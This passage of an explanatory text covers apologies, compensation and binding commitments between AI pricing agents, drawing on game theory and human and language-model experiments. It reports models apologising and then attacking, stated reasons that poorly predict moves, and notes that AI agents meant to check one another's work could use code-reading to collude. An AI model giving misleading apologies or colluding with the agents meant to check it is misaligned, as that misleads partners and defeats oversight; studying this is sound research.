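Suppose A has broken its truce with B in the running example, and B will attack in every later round unless it forgives A. Without forgiveness, A gets 1 a round. If B forgives A and A then keeps the truce, A gets 3 a round, which is 2 more. They can expect to play 1/(1 − δ) more rounds, so forgiveness is worth 2/(1 − δ) to A, or 8 when δ is 0.75.

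Suppose A plans to attack again as soon as B holds back, perhaps because A is about to close down or its instructions reward only this week's profit. A gets 5 instead of 1 in that round, and then B attacks for good, so forgiveness is worth only 4 to A.

If B asks for 5 points before it forgives a breach, an agent that will keep the truce gains by giving them, and an agent that will cheat again does not. Any amount between 4 and 8 points lets B tell the two apart, because only the first agent would agree to it. B could not tell them apart by asking for 3 points, which both would give, or 9, which neither would.

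| δ | Worth of forgiveness to an agent that will cheat at once | Worth to an agent that will keep the truce | Payments that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 0.60 | 4 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 | 4 to 8 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 20 | 4 to 20 |

The range disappears at a δ of 1/2, where permanent retaliation also stops working, so an apology can't restore a truce that neither side had a reason to keep.

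Ho (2012) developed the theory of such signals in *Apologies as Signals*. In his model, a customer who has had a bad experience can't tell whether the firm is untrustworthy or was unlucky. An apology can separate good firms from bad ones if good firms lose less by apologizing, if they gain more from keeping the customer, or if good and bad firms fail in different situations. The example above relies on the second condition. Ho also predicts more apologies in long relationships, which fits the wider range at high values of δ.

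B can let A apologize more than once. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) points out that a player who pays for forgiveness and then cheats loses its partners again and has to pay again. Each payment lets A attack once more and gain 4 points, so at a price of 5 points, A loses a point each time.

A more patient cheat is harder to keep out. If A plans to hold back for two rounds and then attack, forgiveness is worth 2 + 2δ + 4δ² to it, or 5.75 when δ is 0.75, so it would give B 5 points in compensation. B could deter it by asking for 7, but then an honest agent would gain only 1 point by apologising.

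The payment separates the two agents because A gives up the points, no matter who receives them. B lost 3 points in the round when A cheated. If A pays B 5 and the truce resumes, B ends up 2 points better off than if A had kept its word, which gives B a reason to provoke breaches. A could avoid this by paying B 3 and giving the other 2 to charity. Penance is also a kind of payment, but when δ is 0.75 it would have to last three rounds to separate the same two agents, because an agent planning one more attack would sit through one or two.

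### Apologies in evolutionary models

Some researchers study apologies using models in which simulated players follow fixed strategies, and the strategies that earn more become more common. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, give the example of two hunters who regularly share meat until one of them, unusually hungry, keeps it all. If each then responds in kind, they can get stuck in a long series of refusals to share. An apology can end the series if it requires a sacrifice, is impossible to fake, or is some mixture of the two.

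*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) models players who make an agreement and sometimes break it by mistake. Without apologies, players took revenge for the rest of the interaction. With costly apologies and forgiveness, agreements could survive even frequent mistakes, provided that the apology met a "sincerity threshold", which is like the lower limit of 4 in the example. There is also an upper limit, because a player won't pay more for forgiveness than the agreement is worth.

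In an earlier model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), described in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, players who had made no commitment to each other rarely apologised. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, which summarises this research, adds that apologies were especially rare when they were expensive. Pricing agents could therefore agree on the compensation when they make the truce, which would also spare them an argument about the amount after a breach.

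People may have a built-in motive to make amends. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* suggests that guilt helps because it leads people to accept punishment, punish themselves or compensate the person they hurt. A pricing agent instead needs its company's permission to spend money on an apology.

### Apologies when the victim can't tell what happened

*On the Acceptance of Apologies* (Fischbacher and Utikal, 2010) tested free apologies in a game where victims couldn't tell whether their partner had cheated or made a mistake. The 356 participants in Konstanz played in pairs, with a new partner each round. Player A answered a multiple-choice question, such as the capital of Japan. A right answer took 40 points from A and gave player B 120, and a wrong answer changed nothing. B then answered a question with the roles reversed, so B could cheat a cooperative partner by deliberately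 getting it wrong.

Players knew the answers to about 85% of the questions, but in the main version only 68% of B players answered correctly after A did. If B players who tried succeeded 85% of the time, about 20 of every 32 wrong answers were deliberate. B could then write A a message, and A could give up a small amount to take points away from B.

Victims punished 48% of the B players who apologised and 65% of those who wrote nothing. When the game didn't allow messages, victims punished 52%. Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that victims expected an apology and held its absence against the offender, but that receiving one did not make victims more lenient than they were without messages. When victims did punish an apologiser, they took away about as much as they took from the others they punished.

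The apologies were weak evidence of B players' intentions. B players apologised after 41% of wrong answers when A could punish them, but after only 9% when A couldn't. The most profitable strategy for B was to answer wrongly on purpose and then apologise.

When writing a message cost 5 points, the rate of apologies fell from 41% to 30%, but victims found them no more convincing, probably because the fee was too small. Fischbacher and Utikal estimate that an apology saved its sender about 24 points of punishment on average, so even a deliberate cheat would have gained by paying 5.

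In another version, players chose directly whether to give up the 40 points, so A knew that any cheating was deliberate. Victims punished 71% of those who apologised and 57% of those who stayed silent. Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that an apology for deliberate harm makes things worse. But the percentages imply that victims punished 5 of 7 apologisers and 13 of 23 silent players, and they estimate the increase at 14 percentage points in their regression, with a standard error of 13. Fischbacher and Utikal do cite an earlier experiment in which people rejected unfair offers more often when an apology came with them.

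For pricing agents, the difference between these versions matters more than the exact figures. A price of $1.20 for one hour could be a mistake, but a week of pricing one cent below the agreed floor is hard to explain as one. A rival that receives an apology for that week may see the apology as another attempt at deception.

### Apologising for a broken promise

*Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies* (Schniter, Sheremeta and Sznycer, 2013) studied people who had broken an explicit promise. A trustee promised to return some amount between $0 and $20. An investor could then take $5 and end the game, or trust the trustee, who received $20 and decided how much to send back. Investors refused to trust 16.6% of trustees, and 18.8% of those they trusted broke their promises.

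The experimenters then announced an unexpected second game with the same partner and let the trustee write a message beforehand. Promise-breakers tried to win back trust by apologising and promising more than before. The larger promise was an offer of compensation, but the trustee would pay only after the investor had taken the risk again. Like the apology, the offer cost nothing to make, so a trustee who planned to cheat again could make it too.

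Trusting paid off on average in both games, but that average includes trustees who had kept their first promise, so it doesn't show that investors gained by trusting a promise-breaker again. *Predictable and predictive emotions*, a second analysis of the same experiment, reports that 229 pairs took part, which implies only about 36 broken promises in the first game.

The same analysis found that trustees who reported more guilt or shame were more likely to apologise, so a free apology from a person is some evidence of guilt. Of the emotions investors reported, frustration after the first game best predicted whether they would trust again. Knowing whether the trustee had sent a message improved the prediction.

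A language model may apologise only because apologies often follow mistakes in its training text. If so, the apology gives a rival no new information, because it shows only that a mistake has come up in the conversation.

### Late rides and $5 coupons

The largest test of apologies took place at the ride-hailing company Uber. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) followed 1.5 million American riders whose trips in 2017 arrived much later than Uber had estimated, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time. The team's earlier analysis found that riders spent 5–10% less after a very late trip than similar riders whose trips arrived on time.

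Uber randomly assigned riders to eight groups. An hour after their late trip, riders received one of three apologies or none, with or without a $5 coupon for a future trip. In one apology, Uber only expressed regret for the delay. In another, it admitted that the mistake was its fault, and in the third, it said it was working hard to do better.

Over the next week, a coupon raised a rider's spending by about 1.5%, even after subtracting its value, whether it came alone or with the basic apology. Apologies without a coupon made no clear difference in the first week, and their effect grew worse with time. The apology that promised improvement lowered spending by about 1.6% over eight weeks, although that result is only borderline significant.

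Some riders who received the promise of improvement had a second and a third late trip. Uber again chose at random which of them got another apology. A second apology with a coupon did no better than sending nothing new. A third reduced spending, compared with riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies with coupons.

Halperin and colleagues explain this by treating an apology as a promise. It implies that the delay was unusual, so another delay counts as a broken promise as well as a bad trip. "It won't happen again" has the same effect in an email between pricing agents, because it is a new announcement that the next breach will also break.

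The coupons may have worked partly as ordinary discounts. Halperin and colleagues compared them with $5 promotions that Uber sent at random times, which had a much worse effect on net spending. But riders could use the random promotions several times in one week, and that alone lowers spending net of discounts. A separate experiment at Via, another ride company, provides better evidence that compensation after a bad trip works as more than a discount. There, $5 after a bad trip raised net spending, while neither $5 at a random time nor an apology alone had a significant effect.

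Halperin and colleagues cite an experiment on an online auction site in which apologies without money worked better than compensation. They suggest that customers may have seen the money as a bribe, because the seller offered it in return for changing a bad rating. The wording of Uber's emails could have only a limited effect, since riders opened only about 30% of them.

### What language models do after saying sorry

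Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, measured whether language models follow their apologies with restraint. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3, and always paired a model with a copy of itself. The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players try to avoid penalty points:

| Penalties (own, partner's) | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
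|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Hold back while partner attacks | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Attack while partner holds back | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Both attack | 6, 6 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

The experimenters told each agent what it and its partner had supposedly done in a round that neither had played. Shi and colleagues did the same with announcements in their first study. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list. After seeing each other's answers, both chose a move for the next round, and the trial ended.

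In 480 of the 8,640 trials, the agents knew only what had happened in the latest round. In 7,680, they also learned what had happened one round earlier and who had apologised for it. The final 480 trials added compensation.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had attacked and rarely when they hadn't. Claude and Mistral were less selective. Claude sometimes apologised after both sides had held back, but only in the harsh version, where an agent loses 5 points even when both hold back. Mistral nearly always apologised after its partner had attacked it.

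The table shows how often each agent held back in the next round, across the trials with free apologies:

| First agent | After it alone attacked: first agent | Its partner | After both attacked: first agent | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, apologised | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, apologised | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, apologised | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
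| Claude Opus 4.8, did not | 41% | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Mistral Large 3, apologised | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always held back after apologising, but they apologised after almost every attack, so there are few cases without an apology for comparison. A rival that knew it was facing one of these models would have learned little more from the apology. Claude's apologies were more informative. After a one-sided attack, Claude held back 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't.

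Even Claude's apologies were a sign of restraint only in some situations. When its partner had attacked it, Claude held back 48% of the time after apologising and 68% of the time otherwise. After both agents had attacked, Mistral held back 94% of the time without an apology, almost twice as often as with one.

The victims of GPT-5.5 and Gemini often attacked an agent that had apologised and was about to hold back. The victims may have been refusing to forgive, or this may have been a round of penance, in which the offender holds back while the victim attacks. One more round would have shown whether the truce then resumed.

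Mistral produced the clearest case of empty apologies. In 30 trials with no history of earlier rounds, the first agent had held back and the second had attacked. In all 30, both agents apologised and then attacked. When the agents also knew about an earlier round, both held back in 103 of 480 such trials. In almost all of those 103, both had also held back in the earlier round.

Whether Claude apologised seemed to depend on whether its partner had apologised before. After a one-sided attack, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% of the time if Claude alone had. An agent like this may stop apologising to a rival that never apologises, even when the agent itself is at fault.

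The agents' stated reasons poorly predicted what followed. When agents that had attacked alone chose "repair trust" as their reason, both sides held back in about 74% of Claude's trials and 23% of Mistral's.

Confusion may explain some of these mismatches. The instructions called attacking "Option A" and holding back "Option B", and models sometimes mixed up the two. One Claude agent proposed that both sides "cooperate with OptionA going forward", and both then attacked by choosing Option A. A program that compared the agent's message with its move would have found no breach, but a partner that held back because it trusted the word "cooperate" would have lost 10 points. An apology that specifies an amount of compensation leaves less room for this confusion than one that promises cooperation.

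### When the models could pay

In the last 480 trials, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. No model paid anything when it had held back. After a one-sided attack, each model had 30 chances to pay:

| Model | Times it paid | Average payment | Payer then held back | Partner then held back | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
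| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

After both sides had attacked, only Mistral gave compensation. It did so in all 30 trials, giving 2 points on average, and both agents then refrained from attacking in 8 of them.

The signalling theory predicts that agents willing to pay will be the ones that keep the truce, but Claude did the opposite. Both sides held back in 3 of the 14 trials in which it paid, compared with 9 of the 16 in which it only apologised. Mistral gained even less from paying. In 17 of 30 trials, it paid and held back, but its partner attacked.

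The payments averaged between 3.5 and 5 points, which was too small to separate honest agents from cheats even in theory. In the conventional version, an agent that plans to attack once more saves 6 points if its partner forgives it, because it takes a penalty of 0 instead of 6. In the other two versions it saves 8. A cheat could therefore make an average payment and still gain from being forgiven. The rules allowed payments of up to 10 points after a one-sided attack.

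The payments also had no real consequences for later play, because the trial ended after the next move. The experimenters showed both agents their adjusted penalties and described the game as repeated, but a model that treated the next move as its last had no reason to hold back, however much it had paid.

Ufeoshi and colleagues warn that the agents chose whether to pay, so the results don't show what payment causes. This makes the payer's next move hard to interpret, since whatever leads a model to pay may also lead it to hold back. The problem is less serious for the partner's response, because the partner was a separate copy of the model that knew only what the experimenters showed it. Gemini's partner held back in all 8 trials in which Gemini paid, but in only 4 of the 22 in which Gemini just apologised. Something the partner saw probably explains the difference, though it could have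 been the words that came with the payment or the version of the game, rather than the payment itself.

If the transfer of points mattered, it may have worked by making the penalties equal. A transfer of 5 points leaves both agents with a penalty of 5, and one Gemini agent wrote that it was "sharing the penalty equally". A partner that attacks to get even would then have no reason to attack. Claude and Mistral transferred less on average, and their partners attacked more often. This is only a possible explanation, because there were just four models and they differ in many other ways.

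Pairing identical models also limits the results, since a Gemini agent may understand another Gemini agent's gesture better than Claude or Mistral would. An experimenter could pair different models, randomly set the payment to 0, 5 or 9 points, and let the agents keep playing for an unknown number of rounds. If payments work by evening the score, 5 points should restore the truce about as well as 9. If they work by showing that the payer intends to keep its word, only 9 points should be convincing, and only when the agents expect to keep playing.

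## Ways to make an agent's commitment binding

The models that Ufeoshi and colleagues tested could compensate a partner after a breach, but nothing forced them to. Two agents can instead agree on the payment when they make the truce and have a third party collect it if either one cheats. This makes their commitment binding, meaning that something outside the agents changes the payoffs or removes the option to cheat.

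Courts won't enforce price-fixing, so suppose A and B have a lawful truce instead. Their agents have been checking each other's prices every second, which slows both companies' websites, and they agree to check only once an hour. An attack now means going back to checking every second. The payoffs are the same as before. Each company gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

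### Contracts and deposits

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which whoever attacks pays the other 3 points. With A's payoff first, the game becomes:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 3 by holding back, because B has to pay, and 1 by attacking, because the two payments cancel out. Holding back is best whatever B does, so A doesn't need to trust B.

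Any payment above 2 would deter an attack, since an agent gains 2 by attacking a partner that holds back. A payment of 3 also exactly covers the victim's loss, so the victim has no reason to provoke a breach.

A contract is worth little if the cheat can't or won't pay. The agents can avoid this by each leaving a deposit with a third party, which keeps the money after a breach. Suppose the third party detects a breach with probability *q*, and the cheat then forfeits *F*. Attacking a partner that holds back earns 5 − *qF* on average, so A should hold back if

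5 − *qF* ≤ 3, or *F* ≥ 2/*q*.

If B attacks, A gains only 1 by attacking too, so the same forfeit is more than enough. A forfeit of 4 is enough when the third party detects half of all breaches, but when it detects a tenth, each agent has to put up 20, ten times what a round of truce is worth to it. Detection could easily be that poor, because an agent can send its price checks through borrowed internet addresses.

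*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which an agent that breaches a contract loses 6 points to the victim, twice the value of a traded unit. If a seller gains at most one unit's value by not delivering, that penalty would deter it even if only half of all breaches were detected. Detection is not a problem in the simulation because its software enforces the contracts.

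### Mistakes and changes of plan

Penalties also fall on agents that never meant to cheat, which is a common objection to them, but under the contract above the penalty for an accident is fairly mild. An agent that attacks by mistake gets 2 instead of 3, and its partner still gets 3, so the partner has no loss to retaliate for and the truce can continue.

Deposits leave less room for error, especially if the third party sometimes sees a breach that didn't happen. If it wrongly punishes an honest agent with probability *f*, attacking raises the chance of a penalty only from *f* to *q*, so the forfeit has to be at least 2/(*q* − *f*). With a *q* of 0.5 and an *f* of 0.1, the minimum forfeit is 5 points, and an honest agent loses half a point a round on average. If the forfeits go to a third party, the truce is worth joining only when *f* is less than half of *q*, because above that level honest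 agents lose more to false accusations than they gain from peace.

An agent may also promise something its software can't do, as when assistants promised reminders they had no way to send. Tang and colleagues note that philosophers have long regarded such a promise as defective. Penalizing the company for it wouldn't make the next promise more reliable. The contract could allow an hour to correct a mistake, but a cheat could then attack for 59 minutes at a time without penalty.

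Circumstances change, so a long contract needs a way out. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) studies simulated workplace chats and concludes that "standing, not rank" should decide who may release an agent from a promise. In a truce between companies, the party with standing would presumably be the rival that received the promise, so an instruction from the agent's own chief executive would not be enough.

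### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that chooses an agent's move for it. Suppose A and B can each delegate to the mediator or act for themselves. The mediator announces in advance that it will hold back for both if both delegate, and that if only one does, it will attack on that agent's behalf.

If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too. If A acts for itself instead, the mediator attacks it, and A gets 1 by attacking or 0 by holding back. If only A delegates, the mediator attacks on its behalf, so A gets what it would have got by attacking directly. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than acting for itself, and it is better whenever B delegates.

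A mediator makes the agents' moves itself, so nobody has to detect a breach or collect a payment. But it must control all the relevant moves. If A's agent keeps a second account that can still send price checks, delegating to the mediator doesn't bind it. The mediator may also have interests of its own. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites research on auctions showing that many standard designs stop working when the auctioneer can profit from what it knows. Publishing the mediator's rule in advance helps only if the agents can verify that the mediator follows it.

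### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that players can sustain joint restraint in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if they submit programs that read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes his simplest example, CliqueBot, which holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise attacks. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program attacks, and A gets at most 1.

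CliqueBot would attack a program that differed from it by a single space. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will hold back against it, and holds back only if it finds one.

When two copies of DupocBot meet, each waits for proof that the other will hold back, which looks circular. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain for a similar program how Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this problem. Suppose a proof system can prove that "if there is a proof that the programs hold back, they will". According to the theorem, it can then prove outright that they will hold back. DupocBot meets the condition by design, because it holds back whenever it finds such a proof. So the proof exists, and both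 copies find it if the maximum proof length is large enough.

Small changes to such programs can have unexpected effects. CupodBot holds back unless it finds a proof that the other program will attack. Two copies of CupodBot attack each other, even though this rule sounds more generous. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question by proving that DupocBot attacks CupodBot while CupodBot holds back.

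Duclaux and colleagues also worked out how eight such programs fare against one another and simulated populations in which the higher-earning programs spread. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although universal attack was also an equilibrium. When they gave programs only partial information about their opponents, cooperation generally rose with the amount of information. They see this result as both promising and a warning, because AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work could use the same information to collude.

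A language model is itself a program, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can search them for a short proof of what the model will do. To avoid this problem, a model can write a short, readable program that plays on its behalf, or it can read its rival's program and judge what that program will do.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or descriptive class names, and 84% of the time when the researchers had scrambled every name. Those are good results, but an error in about one of every eight programs is a lot for a device meant to make trust unnecessary. The programs also weren't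 written to deceive the model reading them, as a cheater's would be.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten-round games, then rewrote them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's latest version. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But the programs inspected the opponent's code mostly in the first version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they later settled on simple rules that responded to the opponent's earlier moves. The cooperation may therefore come more from repeated play than from readable code.

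Lin and colleagues had a model repeatedly improve its program in response to its opponent's. Their tests used coordination games and a shared foraging task, so they don't show whether this method can sustain a truce that both sides are tempted to break.

Readable code is useful only if the program that B inspected is the one that A runs. *Conditional Recall* points out that a player can modify its code after the inspection. A digital fingerprint, a short string that changes whenever the file does, lets B recognise the file but doesn't prove that A is using it. B would also need a trusted party to run the program, or secure hardware that reports what is running. Any promise that depends on a particular model's character has the same problem. Contracts and deposits avoid it, because the company owes the money whichever model it runs.

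### How the devices compare: CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same language models, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The experimenters told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every possible combination. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

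- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint restraint paid 2 each, joint attack 1, and a lone attacker got 3 while its victim got nothing.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from $2 to $5. If their prices differed, the cheaper seller got its own price plus $2, and the other got that same price minus $2. Each therefore wanted to undercut the other by a dollar, all the way down to $2.
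- In the Trust Game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players could each contribute to a fund that grew by half and was then split equally. Each point contributed returned only half a point to the giver.

With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round but saw records of what their new partners had done. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, the models voted, and the winning design applied. A contract could move points between players based on their actions, but only if every player accepted it.

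In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone attacks, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the published averages, and the other columns convert each game's published payoffs to the same scale.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Public Goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
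| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Contracts did best on average, but their lead over repetition came from two games. They helped most in the Public Goods Game, where a player who withholds its contribution to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player. Contracts were only slightly ahead of repetition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they were behind it in the Trust Game.

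Much of the gap also came from the weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users switched to higher-earning models, the averages rose to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediators and 0.999 for contracts, but fell to 0.021 without any device. Capable models that keep meeting the same partners may therefore need binding devices less than the table suggests.

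Changing the probability of another round to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference to repeated play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can deter defection at any probability of at least 0.5, so the models had enough reason to cooperate at the original value and at both alternatives. The similar results therefore don't mean that the models ignored the future.

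A contract can also bind an agent to a bad deal. Claude averaged 0.557 with contracts and 0.863 with mediators, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 with contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so part of its gain came from other players. The simulation enforced every contract perfectly and for free. The scores therefore show how well models can use such devices, but not how well the devices would work if some violations went undetected or a company refused to pay.

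### Why reputation did so little

Changing partners cut the average from 0.587 to 0.321, even though the models could read each new partner's record. One reason is that many records were bad from the start. In the first round of the Traveler's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game, every model except the two Geminis undercut or free-rode 50% to 100% of the time.

A player that held back also gained little from its good record. When a partner had just attacked somebody else, the models attacked it 80–100% of the time, as a system of punishment requires. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

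Records are also hard to interpret. If A attacks C because C is a known cheat, A's record shows an attack, and B may punish A for it. Cooperation fell further, to 0.227, with the longer chain of records, which let B look up what C had done before. In theory, this should have helped, because B needs that information to tell a justified attack from cheating. In 58% of cases, the models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions and did not mention reciprocity, the idea of rewarding a partner for its good behaviour.

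Reputation worked much better when holding back was already an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a Stag Hunt in which each player's payoff was 5 if both held back. The models averaged 3.67 with no commitment device, 4.33 with contracts, and 4.96 when they changed partners and could see each partner's record. This fits Duffy and Feltovich's finding that people in a Stag Hunt held back more when they could see a partner's last move.

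In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents traded expert services whose quality the buyers couldn't judge. Reputation had less consistent effects there than in experiments with people. In a real market, a company can also retire an agent with a bad record and launch another under a new name. Requiring a deposit from newcomers would make that more expensive, but it would also make entry harder for honest ones.

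### Contracts in plain words and in code

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) examined how the form of a contract affects what agents do with it. Two copies of a model crossed a board of red and blue squares, spending a chip of the matching colour on each move. One had mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to spend their own chips on each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of them, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B, sometimes because they had run out of chips.

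In some games, the players could negotiate an enforceable contract before playing. One kind of contract turned the agreement into a short list of squares, and software made the payments automatically. The other kind kept the negotiation in plain English, and a judge, also a language model, reread it every turn to decide whether it covered a move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the coded contract and 46% with the plain-English one.

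Both types of contract were enforced, so enforcement can't explain the difference between them. Both also covered about the same number of squares, 2.6 per game on average, but the players needed four between them and had to make up the rest with further deals. They proposed half as many of these deals under plain-English contracts as under coded ones, and gave the contract as a reason for 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% under coded contracts. They seem to have thought that a vague agreement covered more than it did.

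Under the coded contract, however, a player that had run out of chips when a payment came due lost its whole score, whether or not it had meant to cheat. Wyse and colleagues also suggest that precise contracts may do less well when the parties can't foresee everything that might happen. An agent could reduce both risks by putting the main obligation in code and leaving exceptions to a judge.

### When only some people bind themselves

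Binding promises did surprisingly badly in an experiment reported in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2011). In groups of four, 180 participants at Purdue University played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each period, players faced a random partner from their group, and there was a 95% chance of another period. If both players held back, they got 25 each. If both attacked, they got 10 each. If only one attacked, the attacker got 30 and the victim got 5. Players could see how many people had attacked, but not who.

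In one version, players could announce before every period that they would hold back or attack, or say "not sure", with no penalty for lying. Of those who had the chance to deceive a group that had unanimously promised to hold back, 42% did so at least once. In another version, players announced their plans every four periods, and anyone could spend 1 point on an audit. An audit took 10 points from every player whose last announcement didn't match their move, except those who had said "not sure".

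Audits made promises more reliable. Players held back in 89% of the periods right after promising to, compared with 64% without audits. But they promised restraint about half as often, 32% of the time instead of 61%. With binding promises, all four members of a group held back together less often than without messages, though the difference was only borderline significant. Average cooperation was about the same by one statistical test and lower by another.

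Camera and colleagues' explanation is that a player who said "not sure" could attack someone who had promised restraint, then pay for an audit to make sure that person didn't attack back. Players who said "not sure" and then attacked made 46% of all audit requests.

The contract between A and B avoids this problem because it binds neither until both have signed. In the Purdue experiment, each player had to decide on a promise without knowing whether the others would make one. The penalty was also slightly too small. Somebody paid for an audit in 45% of periods, so a player who broke a promise gained 5 points and lost about 4.5 on average to the penalty. Under the deposit rule, the penalty should have been at least 11.2 points.

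Free chat raised average cooperation more than 30 percentage points above any other version, and everyone cooperated in the first period. Only 40% of the groups discussed how to punish an attack. People who can agree on a joint plan may therefore do better with ordinary conversation than with a binding promise that each has to make alone.

### When an agent's message binds its company

An agent's email can form a legally binding contract without any special software. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent took part, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the party it would bind.

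UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But a rival can't rely on an action that the company using the system could not reasonably have expected, if the rival knew or should have known this. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

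The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot's statements concerned Air Canada. The chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the airline then refused to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. But the tribunal found that Air Canada had carelessly misinformed a customer, which is different from breaking a promise to a competitor, and its small-claims rulings don't bind other courts.

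These rules leave many truces uncovered. An email counts as a contract only if its terms are definite enough, each side gives something in return, and the parties appear to intend a legal obligation. "Let's both calm down" would probably fail all three tests. A company can also state in advance that nothing its agent writes is binding until a person signs it. If agents use pseudonyms, as in Vending-Bench Arena, the victim of a broken truce may not know whom to sue.

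Even a valid contract may not deter a breach. Courts normally award the victim its loss, which is 3 points in the example, while the attacker gains 2. The attacker therefore expects to lose by cheating only if the victim collects more than two-thirds of the time. A and B could agree on a larger payment to make up for poor detection, but American and English courts can refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the harm or to the interest it protects. A payment large enough to deter cheating might therefore be unenforceable.

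Liability helped the GPT-5.1 agents that Erlei and Meub studied. In single encounters, the market for expert services mostly broke down unless liability rules applied or the experts had instructions to care about everyone's total gains. Software that collects payments automatically could be faster than any court, but it could also enforce deals that no court would enforce, including price-fixing.

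### Threats and the race to commit first

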